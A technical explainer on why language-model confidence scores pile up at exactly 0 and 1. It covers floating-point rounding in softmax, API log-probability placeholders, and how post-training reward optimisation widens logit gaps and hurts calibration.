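# Point masses in language-model confidence: why scores pile up at 0 and 1, and how to model them

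## Confidence scores, calibration and point masses

A language model's confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that represents how likely the model's answer is to be right. Software built on language models uses these scores to decide whether to show an answer, withhold it or pass the question to a stronger model. Often the scores don't vary smoothly from one question to the next, because a large share of questions get exactly the same score, typically the highest possible.

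*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) reports a clear point mass at 1. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 1,531 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects. Its raw confidence (before any correction) was exactly 1 on 45.7% of the questions. It answered 74.9% of all the questions correctly.

### Three ways to obtain a score

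A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so the whole response is one token. This is the setting in which *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) treats the calibration of next-token probabilities as meaningful. Zellinger and Thomson look up the probabilities of the answer letters and use the largest as the confidence score. With four choices, this score cannot reach 0, because the largest probability is at least a quarter of the four letters' total, which is 1 if no other token has any probability.

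Such data can still contain zeros that come from a scoring rule and carry no information about the model's probabilities. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) searched each reply for an answer letter and recorded that token's probability, measured against the whole vocabulary. When the search found no answer, they recorded a 0.

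Open-ended questions need another method, because a right answer may run to many tokens and have many wordings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022) had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and named the resulting probability P(True). Zellinger and Thomson's version of the follow-up prompt allows only "Y" or "N", and the score is the probability of "Y". In an earlier paper, *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024), they treat the two probabilities as summing to 1. The score is therefore 0 when all the probability is on "N", and scores can pile up at both 0 and 1.

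Both methods yield token-probability confidence. Verbalised confidence is a confidence level that the model writes in its reply. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked for an integer from 0 to 100, where 0 meant no confidence and 100 absolute certainty. The model can give 0 as easily as any other number on the scale, and obtaining the score requires no access to the model's probabilities.

The three scores are not interchangeable, and even a single type of score varies with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open models' answers to four question sets and computed each answer's token score (the geometric mean of its token probabilities) after different preceding texts. The mean score for the same answers was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. A confidence score therefore means little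 unless the prompt is known.

### From logits to log probabilities

A model does not compute probabilities directly. For each token $y$ in its vocabulary $V$ it first computes a logit $L(y)$, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{L(y)}}{\sum_{z \in V} e^{L(z)}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only the tokens A, B, C and D, with logits 5, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 159.5, so A gets a probability of 0.930, B 0.046, C 0.017 and D 0.006. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding 10 to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged. The gap of 3 between A and B makes A $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable as B. A gap of 10 would make it about 22,000 times as probable.

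The exponential of a finite number is always above 0, so when the logits are finite, the formula gives every token a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The exact 1s in the GPT-4o Mini data must therefore arise somewhere between this formula and the number a user receives.

Users usually receive the logarithm of a probability. According to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide to the company's programming interface, the interface can return the log probabilities of each output token and a few likely alternatives. Raising $e$ to the log probability recovers the probability. In the example, the log probability of A is −0.072. A log probability of 0.0 means a probability of 1, and minus infinity means a probability of 0.

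A reported probability of exactly 0 or 1 may not be the model's actual probability. In OpenAI's Java library, the reference page *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob* gives −9999.0 as the log probability of any token outside the 20 most likely. Converting this to a probability returns 0, because $e^{-9999}$ is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent, but the token may only be unlikely. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin and print the result. Their table lists the probability of "Heads" as 1.0 and the entropy as 0.0002 bits. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is 0 only when one outcome has all the probability. An entropy of 0.0002 bits fits a probability of about 0.99999, which the table rounds to 1.0.

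### Calibration and its error

A score is calibrated if, among the answers that receive a score of $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. If 60 answers have a score of 0.95 and 40 have a score of 0.55, calibration requires that 57 of the 60 and 22 of the 40 be right. If only 48 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that group is 0.80 and the score overstates it by 0.15.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one number. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

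$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. In the example, the two groups fall into separate bins. If 22 of the 40 answers in the second group are right, the second gap is 0 and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The result depends on the choice of bins. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, which works poorly when many scores tie.

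Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a calibrated score may be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help identify the wrong 30%. A poorly calibrated score can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, as in Plaut and colleagues' hypothetical model that scores 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Most of the 14 chat models they measured were clearly overconfident, but the scores of the ten most accurate models separated right from wrong answers better than chance in 99 of 100 tests.

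Zellinger and Thomson correct raw confidence by fitting a logistic regression to a few hundred questions with known answers. The regression converts raw confidence into calibrated confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Published calibration figures for current models are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

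### Point masses and mixed distributions

The marginal distribution of a model's confidence is the distribution of its scores over all questions, without regard to other models. Its cumulative distribution function $F(x)$ gives the share of scores at or below $x$. For a continuous quantity $F$ rises without jumps, and any single value has probability 0. A point mass, or atom, is a value $a$ at which $F$ does jump, and the height of the jump is the probability of that value:

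$$P(X = a) = F(a) - \lim_{x \uparrow a} F(x)$$

For GPT-4o Mini on MMLU, $F$ reaches 0.543 just below a score of 1, then jumps to 1 at that score. The jump of 0.457 is the point mass.

A smooth probability density cannot represent a point mass, as these ten made-up scores show: 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.84, 0.91, 1, 1, 1, 1. The interval from 0.99 to 1 contains 0.4 of the data, and so does any narrower interval that ends at 1. The probability a density assigns to an interval is the area under its curve there. If the curve is never higher than 5, it assigns at most 0.05 to the interval from 0.99 to 1 and at most 0.005 to the interval from 0.999 to 1. A higher curve has the same problem on a narrower interval. With a peak of height 40, it can assign 0.4 to the first interval but at most 0.04 to the second, a tenth of what the data require.

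The single score at 0.78 also makes the observed $F$ jump, by 0.1, because every finite sample is a set of separate points. Under a continuous distribution, a second score of exactly 0.78 has probability 0, so with 1,000 scores that jump shrinks to 0.001. At a true atom, the jump instead approaches the atom's probability as the sample grows. Four identical values among ten would have probability 0 if the scores came from a density and had not been rounded.

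A mixed distribution has room for both kinds of behaviour. With possible atoms at 0 and 1, its distribution function is

$$F(x) = w_0\,\mathbf{1}[x \ge 0] + w_1\,\mathbf{1}[x \ge 1] + (1 - w_0 - w_1)\,G(x)$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the probabilities of the two atoms, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $G$ is a continuous distribution function. For the ten scores, $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = 0.4$, and $G$ has to describe only the six scores below 1.

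Verbalised confidence fits this form less well. An integer from 0 to 100 can take only 101 values, so its distribution consists entirely of atoms. Dai and Wang found that six models used between 15 and 28 of those values, and that each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its replies. A continuous component can only approximate the distribution of the remaining values.

### Overconfidence, saturation and point masses

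Writers often confuse overconfidence, saturation and point masses, which call for different remedies. Overconfidence means scores exceed accuracy. Saturation means scores crowd very close to an end of the scale. A point mass requires scores that are exactly equal, anywhere on the scale.

Overconfidence can occur in the middle of the scale. For example, scores could spread without ties from 0.6 to 0.8 while only half of the answers are right. Kim and Kang's data are fairly close to this example. The mean token score was .732, and scores exceeded accuracy on average in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Some scores may have been near 1, but a mean of .732 shows that overconfidence does not require most scores to be there.

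If 1,000 different scores are spread evenly between 0.99 and 1, and 995 of the answers are right, the scores are saturated but match the accuracy overall, and no two are equal. Real models also show saturation without a sizeable atom, though usually with overconfidence. Zellinger and Thomson describe the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models as clustering near 1, but Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, returned exactly 1 on only 0.1% of the MMLU questions. Measured saturation also depends on the cut-off. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, counted every stated confidence of 95% or more as saturated and found that an average of 91.7% of answers from seven small models met that threshold. This count pools 95, 98 and 100, so it does not give the size of any one atom.

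A model that always gives a confidence score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has a point mass at 0.7, even though its scores are far from 0 and 1 and it is calibrated.

GPT-4o Mini's atom of 45.7% at 1 and overall accuracy of 74.9% do not by themselves prove overconfidence. If the model had been right on every question with a score of 1, an accuracy of about 54% on the remaining questions would produce the same total. If all of its errors had instead fallen on questions with a score of 1, its accuracy there would have been about 45%. Distinguishing between these cases requires the accuracy at the atom, which Dai and Wang report for a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model wrote a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those, so its point mass is both saturated and overconfident.

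## How a token probability becomes exactly 0 or 1

With finite logits, softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, but GPT-4o Mini returned exactly 1 on nearly half of the MMLU questions. This can happen because computers round the result of each step in a calculation. If the top token's logit is far enough above the others, its probability rounds to 1. Exact zeros usually have other causes, such as an interface that omits unlikely tokens.

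### How far ahead the top token must be

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, as a power of two times a number with a fixed count $p$ of binary digits. The 32-bit format, float32, has 24 digits. AI hardware also uses the 16-bit formats float16, which has 11 digits, and bfloat16, which has only 8 but covers a far wider range of sizes. The available numbers are evenly spaced between consecutive powers of two. The spacing is $2^{1-p}$ from 1 to 2 and $2^{-p}$ from 0.5 to 1, so the nearest neighbours of 1 in bfloat16 are 0.9961 and 1.0078.

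Suppose the top token has a single rival, and let $g$ be the logit gap between them. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by the exponential of the top logit gives the top token's probability as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

The computer rounds the denominator to the nearest available number. That number is 1 if $e^{-g}$ is at most half the spacing above 1 (in a tie, the standard rule picks 1):

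$$e^{-g} \le 2^{-p} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g \ge p \ln 2$$

For float32, the limit is 24 × 0.693 = 16.6. If a program instead carries extra digits through the division and rounds only the final probability, the narrower spacing below 1 applies, so $1 - P$ must be at most $2^{-(p+1)}$ for $P$ to round to 1. The gap must then be at least $\ln(2^{p+1} - 1)$, which is about 0.7 higher than the first limit.

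| Format | Binary digits $p$ | Spacing just above 1 | Gap at which the denominator rounds to 1 | Gap at which the finished probability rounds to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 0.00000012 | 16.6 | 17.3 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0078 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

For example, at a gap of 6, the true probability is 0.9975. With a bfloat16 denominator, the computed probability is 1, whereas rounding only the final probability to bfloat16 gives 0.9961.

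Interfaces usually report the logarithm of $P$, which is minus the logarithm of the denominator. If the denominator becomes 1, the log probability is exactly 0.0. Floating-point formats can represent many numbers near 0, and even bfloat16 can hold a value close to −0.0025, the log probability at a gap of 6. A returned 0.0 therefore suggests that the software rounded something to 1 before taking the logarithm.

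In a real vocabulary, the exponentials of many unlikely tokens add up. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, puts the vocabulary behind OpenAI's interface at more than 200,000 tokens. If 200,000 tokens each have a logit 25 below the top token's, their exponentials sum to that of a single token 12.8 below it, which is enough to keep a float32 denominator above 1. The order of addition can also matter. Three tokens with logits 6 below the top token's bring the denominator to 1.0074, which bfloat16 rounds to 1.0078. But if the program adds their exponentials to 1 one at a time in bfloat16, each sum rounds back to 1.

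### Why exact zeros have other causes

Floating-point numbers are closer together near 0 than near 1. The largest float32 number below 1 is about 0.00000006 away from it, whereas the smallest positive one is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. When the top token's logit is 20 above its rival's, float32 arithmetic therefore rounds the top token's probability to exactly 1 but gives the rival about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Computing the rival's probability as 1 minus the top token's would give 0 instead.

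Without that subtraction, a small probability underflows to 0 when it is below the format's range. For $e^{-g}$, this happens at a gap of about 104 in float32, 93 in bfloat16, and 17.3 in float16, which has a much narrower range.

Software can also set a token's logit to minus infinity, as some sampling methods do to discard all but the most likely tokens. The discarded tokens then have a probability of exactly 0. If only one token remains, its probability is exactly 1, however small its original lead over the others.

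Interfaces also produce zeros because they return log probabilities for only a few tokens. In OpenAI's 2023 guide, users could request up to five alternatives, and the limit later rose to 20. Tokens outside the top 20 get a placeholder log probability of −9999.0. According to *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob*, a page in the company's Java documentation, this includes the token that the model wrote if it falls outside the top 20.

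A probability of 0 can come from a placeholder that doesn't indicate how likely the token was. *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes two examples. In one, a model writing a poem chose the word "are", which was not among its 20 most likely tokens, and the interface reported a log probability of −9999, which converts to a probability of 0. The last token on the list had a log probability of −5.77, so the probability of "are" could have been as high as 0.3%. In the other, a user received −9999 for brackets and colons in structured output, along with an empty list of alternatives.

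vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, returns nothing for a token outside the requested list. A reply in *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, on the vLLM forum, suggests filling in a low value such as −100 or −9999. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, −100 converts to a probability of $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ and −9999 to exactly 0. Either way, every missing token gets the same score, and the data acquire a point mass that the model's own probabilities may not have.

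This matters most for yes/no follow-up questions, where the score is the probability of "Y". If "N" is far ahead, other spellings of "N" may fill the list and push "Y" out. A multiple-choice score is safer because it uses only the most probable answer letter. Some replies contain no log probabilities at all. A user in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, another OpenAI forum thread, gives function calls as an example. Recording a missing value as 0 would also create a false point mass.

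### Clues in OpenAI's log probabilities

A user in the −9999 thread posted log probabilities that allow a check on how OpenAI rounds. For the first word of one reply, GPT-4o Mini gave the top token −0.0000298 and the next four tokens −10.87503, −11.75003, −13.12503 and −15.37503. Softmax itself produces the matching final digits, which the user took as a sign that OpenAI was altering the values. Each token's log probability is the negative of its logit gap from the top token, minus the logarithm of a denominator shared by all tokens. Here the gaps are 10.875, 11.75, 13.125 and 15.375, and the logarithm is about 0.00003.

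The denominator for that reply cannot have been 16-bit, because at a gap of 10.875 either 16-bit format would have rounded it to 1 and returned a log probability of 0.0 for the top token. The four listed rivals have a combined probability of 0.000029, nearly all of the top token's distance from 1, so the reported value came from a sum with much finer resolution.

The gaps are all multiples of 0.125, a step that recurs throughout the thread. Bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 have this spacing, so the model may store its logits in bfloat16 before computing the softmax at higher precision. A separate rounding rule could also produce the same steps. Rounding two logits to steps of 0.125 changes the gap between them by at most 0.125, which is far too little to turn an ordinary lead into a probability of exactly 1.

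The thread also includes an example of a score of 1. One token in the poem has a log probability of 0.000000, which is 23.4 above that of the next most likely token. Six decimals could hide a small difference from 0, but the other listed values show that any difference must be tiny. The last listed token has a log probability of −30.25. Even if 200,000 unlisted tokens were all that likely, their combined probability would be about a quarter of the amount needed to keep a float32 denominator above 1. The list also includes 19 other tokens with finite log probabilities, so no sampling filter had removed them. The probabilities add up to very slightly more than 100%, as the user complained, because the top one was rounded up to 1 while the others kept their small values.

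If OpenAI used float32 when Zellinger and Thomson ran their tests, GPT-4o Mini's leading answer letter was about 17 million times as probable as all other tokens combined on 45.7% of the MMLU questions. The model got a quarter of all the questions wrong. The thread's printouts make very wide logit gaps a more likely explanation than a coarse softmax, although the printouts date from a different time and OpenAI may have changed its software in between.

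### How often nine models returned certainty

Zellinger and Thomson counted how often each of nine models returned a log probability of 0.0 or minus infinity on six benchmarks. MMLU and MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions) are multiple-choice tests. For TriviaQA (trivia), XSum (news summaries), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers), the model answers a follow-up question with "Y" or "N". The table gives the rates in percent.

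| Model | MMLU | MedMCQA | TriviaQA | XSum | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Coder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
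| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.5 | 79.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 45.7 | 27.8 | 76.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

The test sets contain 1,531 questions for MMLU, 517 for TruthfulQA and 1,000 for each of the others, so a rate of 0.0% means that no score was exact. On the four yes/no benchmarks, the rates combine scores of 0 and 1. Qwen2.5 72B answered 95.4% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so most of its exact scores there are probably 1s, but the table does not list 0s and 1s separately.

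All nine models had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. For five of them, the share of exact values was 0.0% on every benchmark, so tuning alone does not produce exact values, though it can widen logit gaps. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, concluded that instruction tuning concentrates probability on too few options. They asked GPT-4o for the colour of a marble drawn from a nearly even mix, and it gave "red" a probability of 99.7% when the correct value was 50.2%. This corresponds to a logit gap of about 5.8, roughly a third of what float32 needs for an exact 1. With a bfloat16 denominator, the probability would have rounded to 1.

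Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest accuracy on MMLU, 85.2%, but returned certainty on only one or two questions. GPT-4o was right on 99.0% of the XSum tasks but never returned an exact score. On every benchmark, it had a lower certainty rate than GPT-4o Mini, which is smaller and usually less accurate.

Question type affects models in opposite ways. GPT-4o returned certainty mostly on multiple-choice questions, whereas Qwen2.5 72B never did on those questions but had a certainty rate of 79.4% on GSM8K. The GSM8K prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, which may determine the answer before the model gives the scored token. Llama 3.1 405B followed the same prompt and got 97.1% right, but its certainty rate was only 0.5%.

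Exact scores also occur with Qwen2.5 72B, a model whose weights are public. Zellinger and Thomson ran all the Llama and Qwen models through Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, and ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini through OpenAI's own interface. No model ran on both services, so the difference between the GPT and Llama rates could come from the models, the serving software or both.

Comparing models within one service avoids this problem, at least if the service treats them alike. On OpenAI's interface, XSum rates were 38.1% for GPT-4o Mini and 0.0% for GPT-4o. On Fireworks, GSM8K rates ranged from 0.0% to 79.4%. A service-wide rounding rule can explain these differences only if the logit gaps also differ.

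A low-precision softmax used only for Qwen2.5 72B is also unlikely. With a bfloat16 denominator, any answer letter with a true probability above about 0.996 could have scored exactly 1, yet the model gave no exact score on 2,531 multiple-choice questions. The raw probabilities of instruction-tuned models are often close to 1, so at least one of the 2,531 probably passed that mark. Very wide logit gaps on GSM8K and narrower ones elsewhere fit the figures better, although only the logits could confirm this.

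### Quantization as a possible cause

Zellinger and Thomson write that models return perfect confidence "possibly as a result of performance optimizations such as quantization". Quantization means storing a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, with fewer bits to save memory and time. They did not test the idea by running one model at several levels of precision.

Quantization could contribute by changing the weights enough to widen the logit gaps, or the serving software could calculate the softmax in a low-precision format. A service can store weights in 8 or 4 bits and still sum the softmax denominator in float32. In that case, quantization produces an exact 1 only if it pushes the gap past about 16.6. The GPT-4o Mini values in the forum thread are evidence against a low-precision softmax at OpenAI in 2025, but they don't show whether quantized weights had widened the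 gaps.

With an open model, researchers could test this directly by running the same questions through the original and the quantized weights, saving the logits, and calculating softmax from both sets in float32 and in 64-bit arithmetic. If the quantized weights produced more gaps above 16.6, quantization would be a cause. If the gaps stayed the same and exact 1s appeared only with a low-precision softmax, the cause would be the final calculation. The 64-bit format has 53 binary digits of precision, so the softmax denominator rounds to 1 only at a gap of about 36.7, and many scores that tie at 1 in float32 would become distinct.

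Users of an interface can sometimes recover the same information without the logits. When the top token's log probability rounds to 0.0, those of its rivals do not, so a reply that lists alternatives still shows the gap. In the poem, the listed rivals had a combined probability of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, which is a better estimate of $1 - P$ than 0. Such estimates would separate scores that tie at 1, but it would take another test to show whether a lead of 23 predicts a right answer better than a lead of 17.

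### Which proprietary models still return log probabilities

These checks are becoming harder to run on the newest proprietary models. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out requests for log probabilities when they move to GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

OpenAI's support for log probabilities has been uneven across the models in between. In spring 2026, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that the original GPT-5 series rejected requests for them with the message that reasoning models do not support them. GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4 returned a log probability for the token they generated. In one user's tests, GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, while the other three failed when asked for two or more. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained log probabilities with reasoning switched off but got an empty list after asking for output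 in a fixed format.

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, the two proprietary models in Zellinger and Thomson's table, were still on its model list in August 2026.

In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A developer, J_Kvt, later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but two newer models did not (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply on Google's forum was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intentional.

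Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models, but it ignores requests for log probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Documentation from Pydantic, which makes programming tools, lists settings for requesting log probabilities from xAI's Grok models but does not specify which models support them.

Open models avoid these limits because anyone who runs the weights can read the logits. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open GPT-OSS-120B as scientific agents, but analyzed token-level confidence only for GPT-OSS-120B.

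## How training after pretraining makes models more certain

The exact 1s in GPT-4o Mini's scores probably come from very wide logit gaps, which pretraining alone gives little reason to expect. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Suppose answer A is right on 60% of a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, and B is right on the other 40%. If the text always gives the right answer and the model gives A a probability of $p$, the average training loss is $-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1-p)$. The loss is lowest at the calibrated value, $p = 0.6$, where the logit gap is only about 0.4.

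Developers then train the model further, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining loss to example replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) favours replies that people prefer, usually by using a second model, called a reward model, to score them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct. RLHF and RLVR both maximise a reward, and the probabilities that earn the most reward are usually not calibrated.

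### How a small reward difference becomes near-certainty

Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For one question, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ the average reward for that answer. Training then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

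The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight of the penalty is $\beta$.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. An extra unit of probability on answer $y$ adds $r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta$, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

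$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B and taking logarithms removes $Z$:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log-odds between the two answers. For single-token answers, it equals the gap between their logits, so training widens that gap by the reward difference divided by $\beta$.

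In the example, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With $\beta = 0.02$, the difference of 0.2 adds 10 to the gap, which grows from 0.4 to 10.4. The probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.99997, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other starting probabilities, assuming each is calibrated.

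| Starting probability of A | Reward difference | Logit gap after training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 5.2 | 0.9945 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 10.4 | 0.99997 |
| 0.66 | 0.32 | 16.7 | 0.99999994 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 20.8 | 0.9999999991 |

Training keeps the order of the starting probabilities but makes the differences between them tiny. In float32, every starting probability of about 0.66 or more would give a score that rounds to exactly 1. The resulting atom would mix questions the model gets right two times in three with questions it always gets right.

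Real training may stop before it reaches the optimum, and developers rarely publish $\beta$ for commercial models. If a model memorises the right answer to a training question, the reward difference on that question is 1 and the gap grows by 50. Some researchers drop the penalty altogether, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The optimum then puts all the probability on the better answer, even if that answer is right only 51% of the time, and the gap stays finite only because training ends.

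*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also contrasts supervised training, which matches probabilities to frequencies in the data, with reinforcement learning, which concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward.

### Token probabilities before and after training

Base models, which have had only pretraining, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, a finding for which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one proposed cause, "preference collapse", in which training for human preference makes a model neglect alternative answers that could be right and concentrate its probability on the most likely answer.

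*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares the training stages of an 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 family, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The share of replies that met the paper's criterion for a confident error was about 0.28% in the base model. It rose to 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning, 2.79% after direct preference optimization (DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model) and 3.83% after RLVR. The first-token probabilities also became more concentrated at every stage.

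The formula fits the two reward-based stages but not the fourfold rise after supervised fine-tuning, because that stage doesn't maximise a reward. The rise may occur because fine-tuning data usually contain only one reply per prompt, so a model that sees the same examples repeatedly can lower its loss by becoming nearly certain of those replies.

Further evidence suggests that some of the certainty arises before reinforcement learning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled several replies per question from models that had not yet had RLVR. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the models gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99 in more than 97% of the replies. RLVR can only reinforce replies the model produces, so it had very few less confident replies to favour.

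RLVR can still make overconfident models more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), every model tested on problems from the AMC mathematics competitions had an ECE above 0.3, mainly because the models were overconfident. Their confidence then rose further during RLVR.

### How rewards affect a stated confidence

If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, then at the optimum the distribution of verbalised confidence after a given answer is the same as in the starting model. This is because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is equal for every number the model could write after that answer, so their relative probabilities don't change.

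The overall distribution can still shift. If a model tends to write 90 after right answers to a question and 60 after wrong ones, training that removes the wrong answers also removes most of the 60s. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the numbers near their original values, so they can drift as other parts of the model change.

Damani and colleagues found such drift when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. In the correctness-only run, the model stated its confidence only when tested after training. It answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that always stated full confidence would get the same scores, because 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. Before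 training, the model answered 39.7% correctly and had an ECE of 0.53, so its average confidence was at most about 0.93.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards control the stated number. In their setting, a right answer with confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. Their main theorem concerns rewards for which some function $h$, never positive, satisfies

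$$f'(c) = (c-1)\,h(c), \qquad g'(c) = c\,h(c)$$

The slope of the expected reward is then $h(c)(c - p)$. If $h$ is always negative, the slope is positive below $p$ and negative above it, so the best confidence to state is $p$. With a reward for correctness alone, $h$ is 0 everywhere and every stated confidence earns the same expected reward. The theorem also requires that a right answer earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, which removes any incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

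Rewards that are highest at the same stated confidence can still penalize errors in that confidence differently. The table uses Tan and colleagues' formulas to show how much expected reward a model loses by stating a confidence of 0.8 or 0.4 when the true probability is 0.6. The Brier reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

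| Reward | Loss from stating 0.8 | Loss from stating 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |

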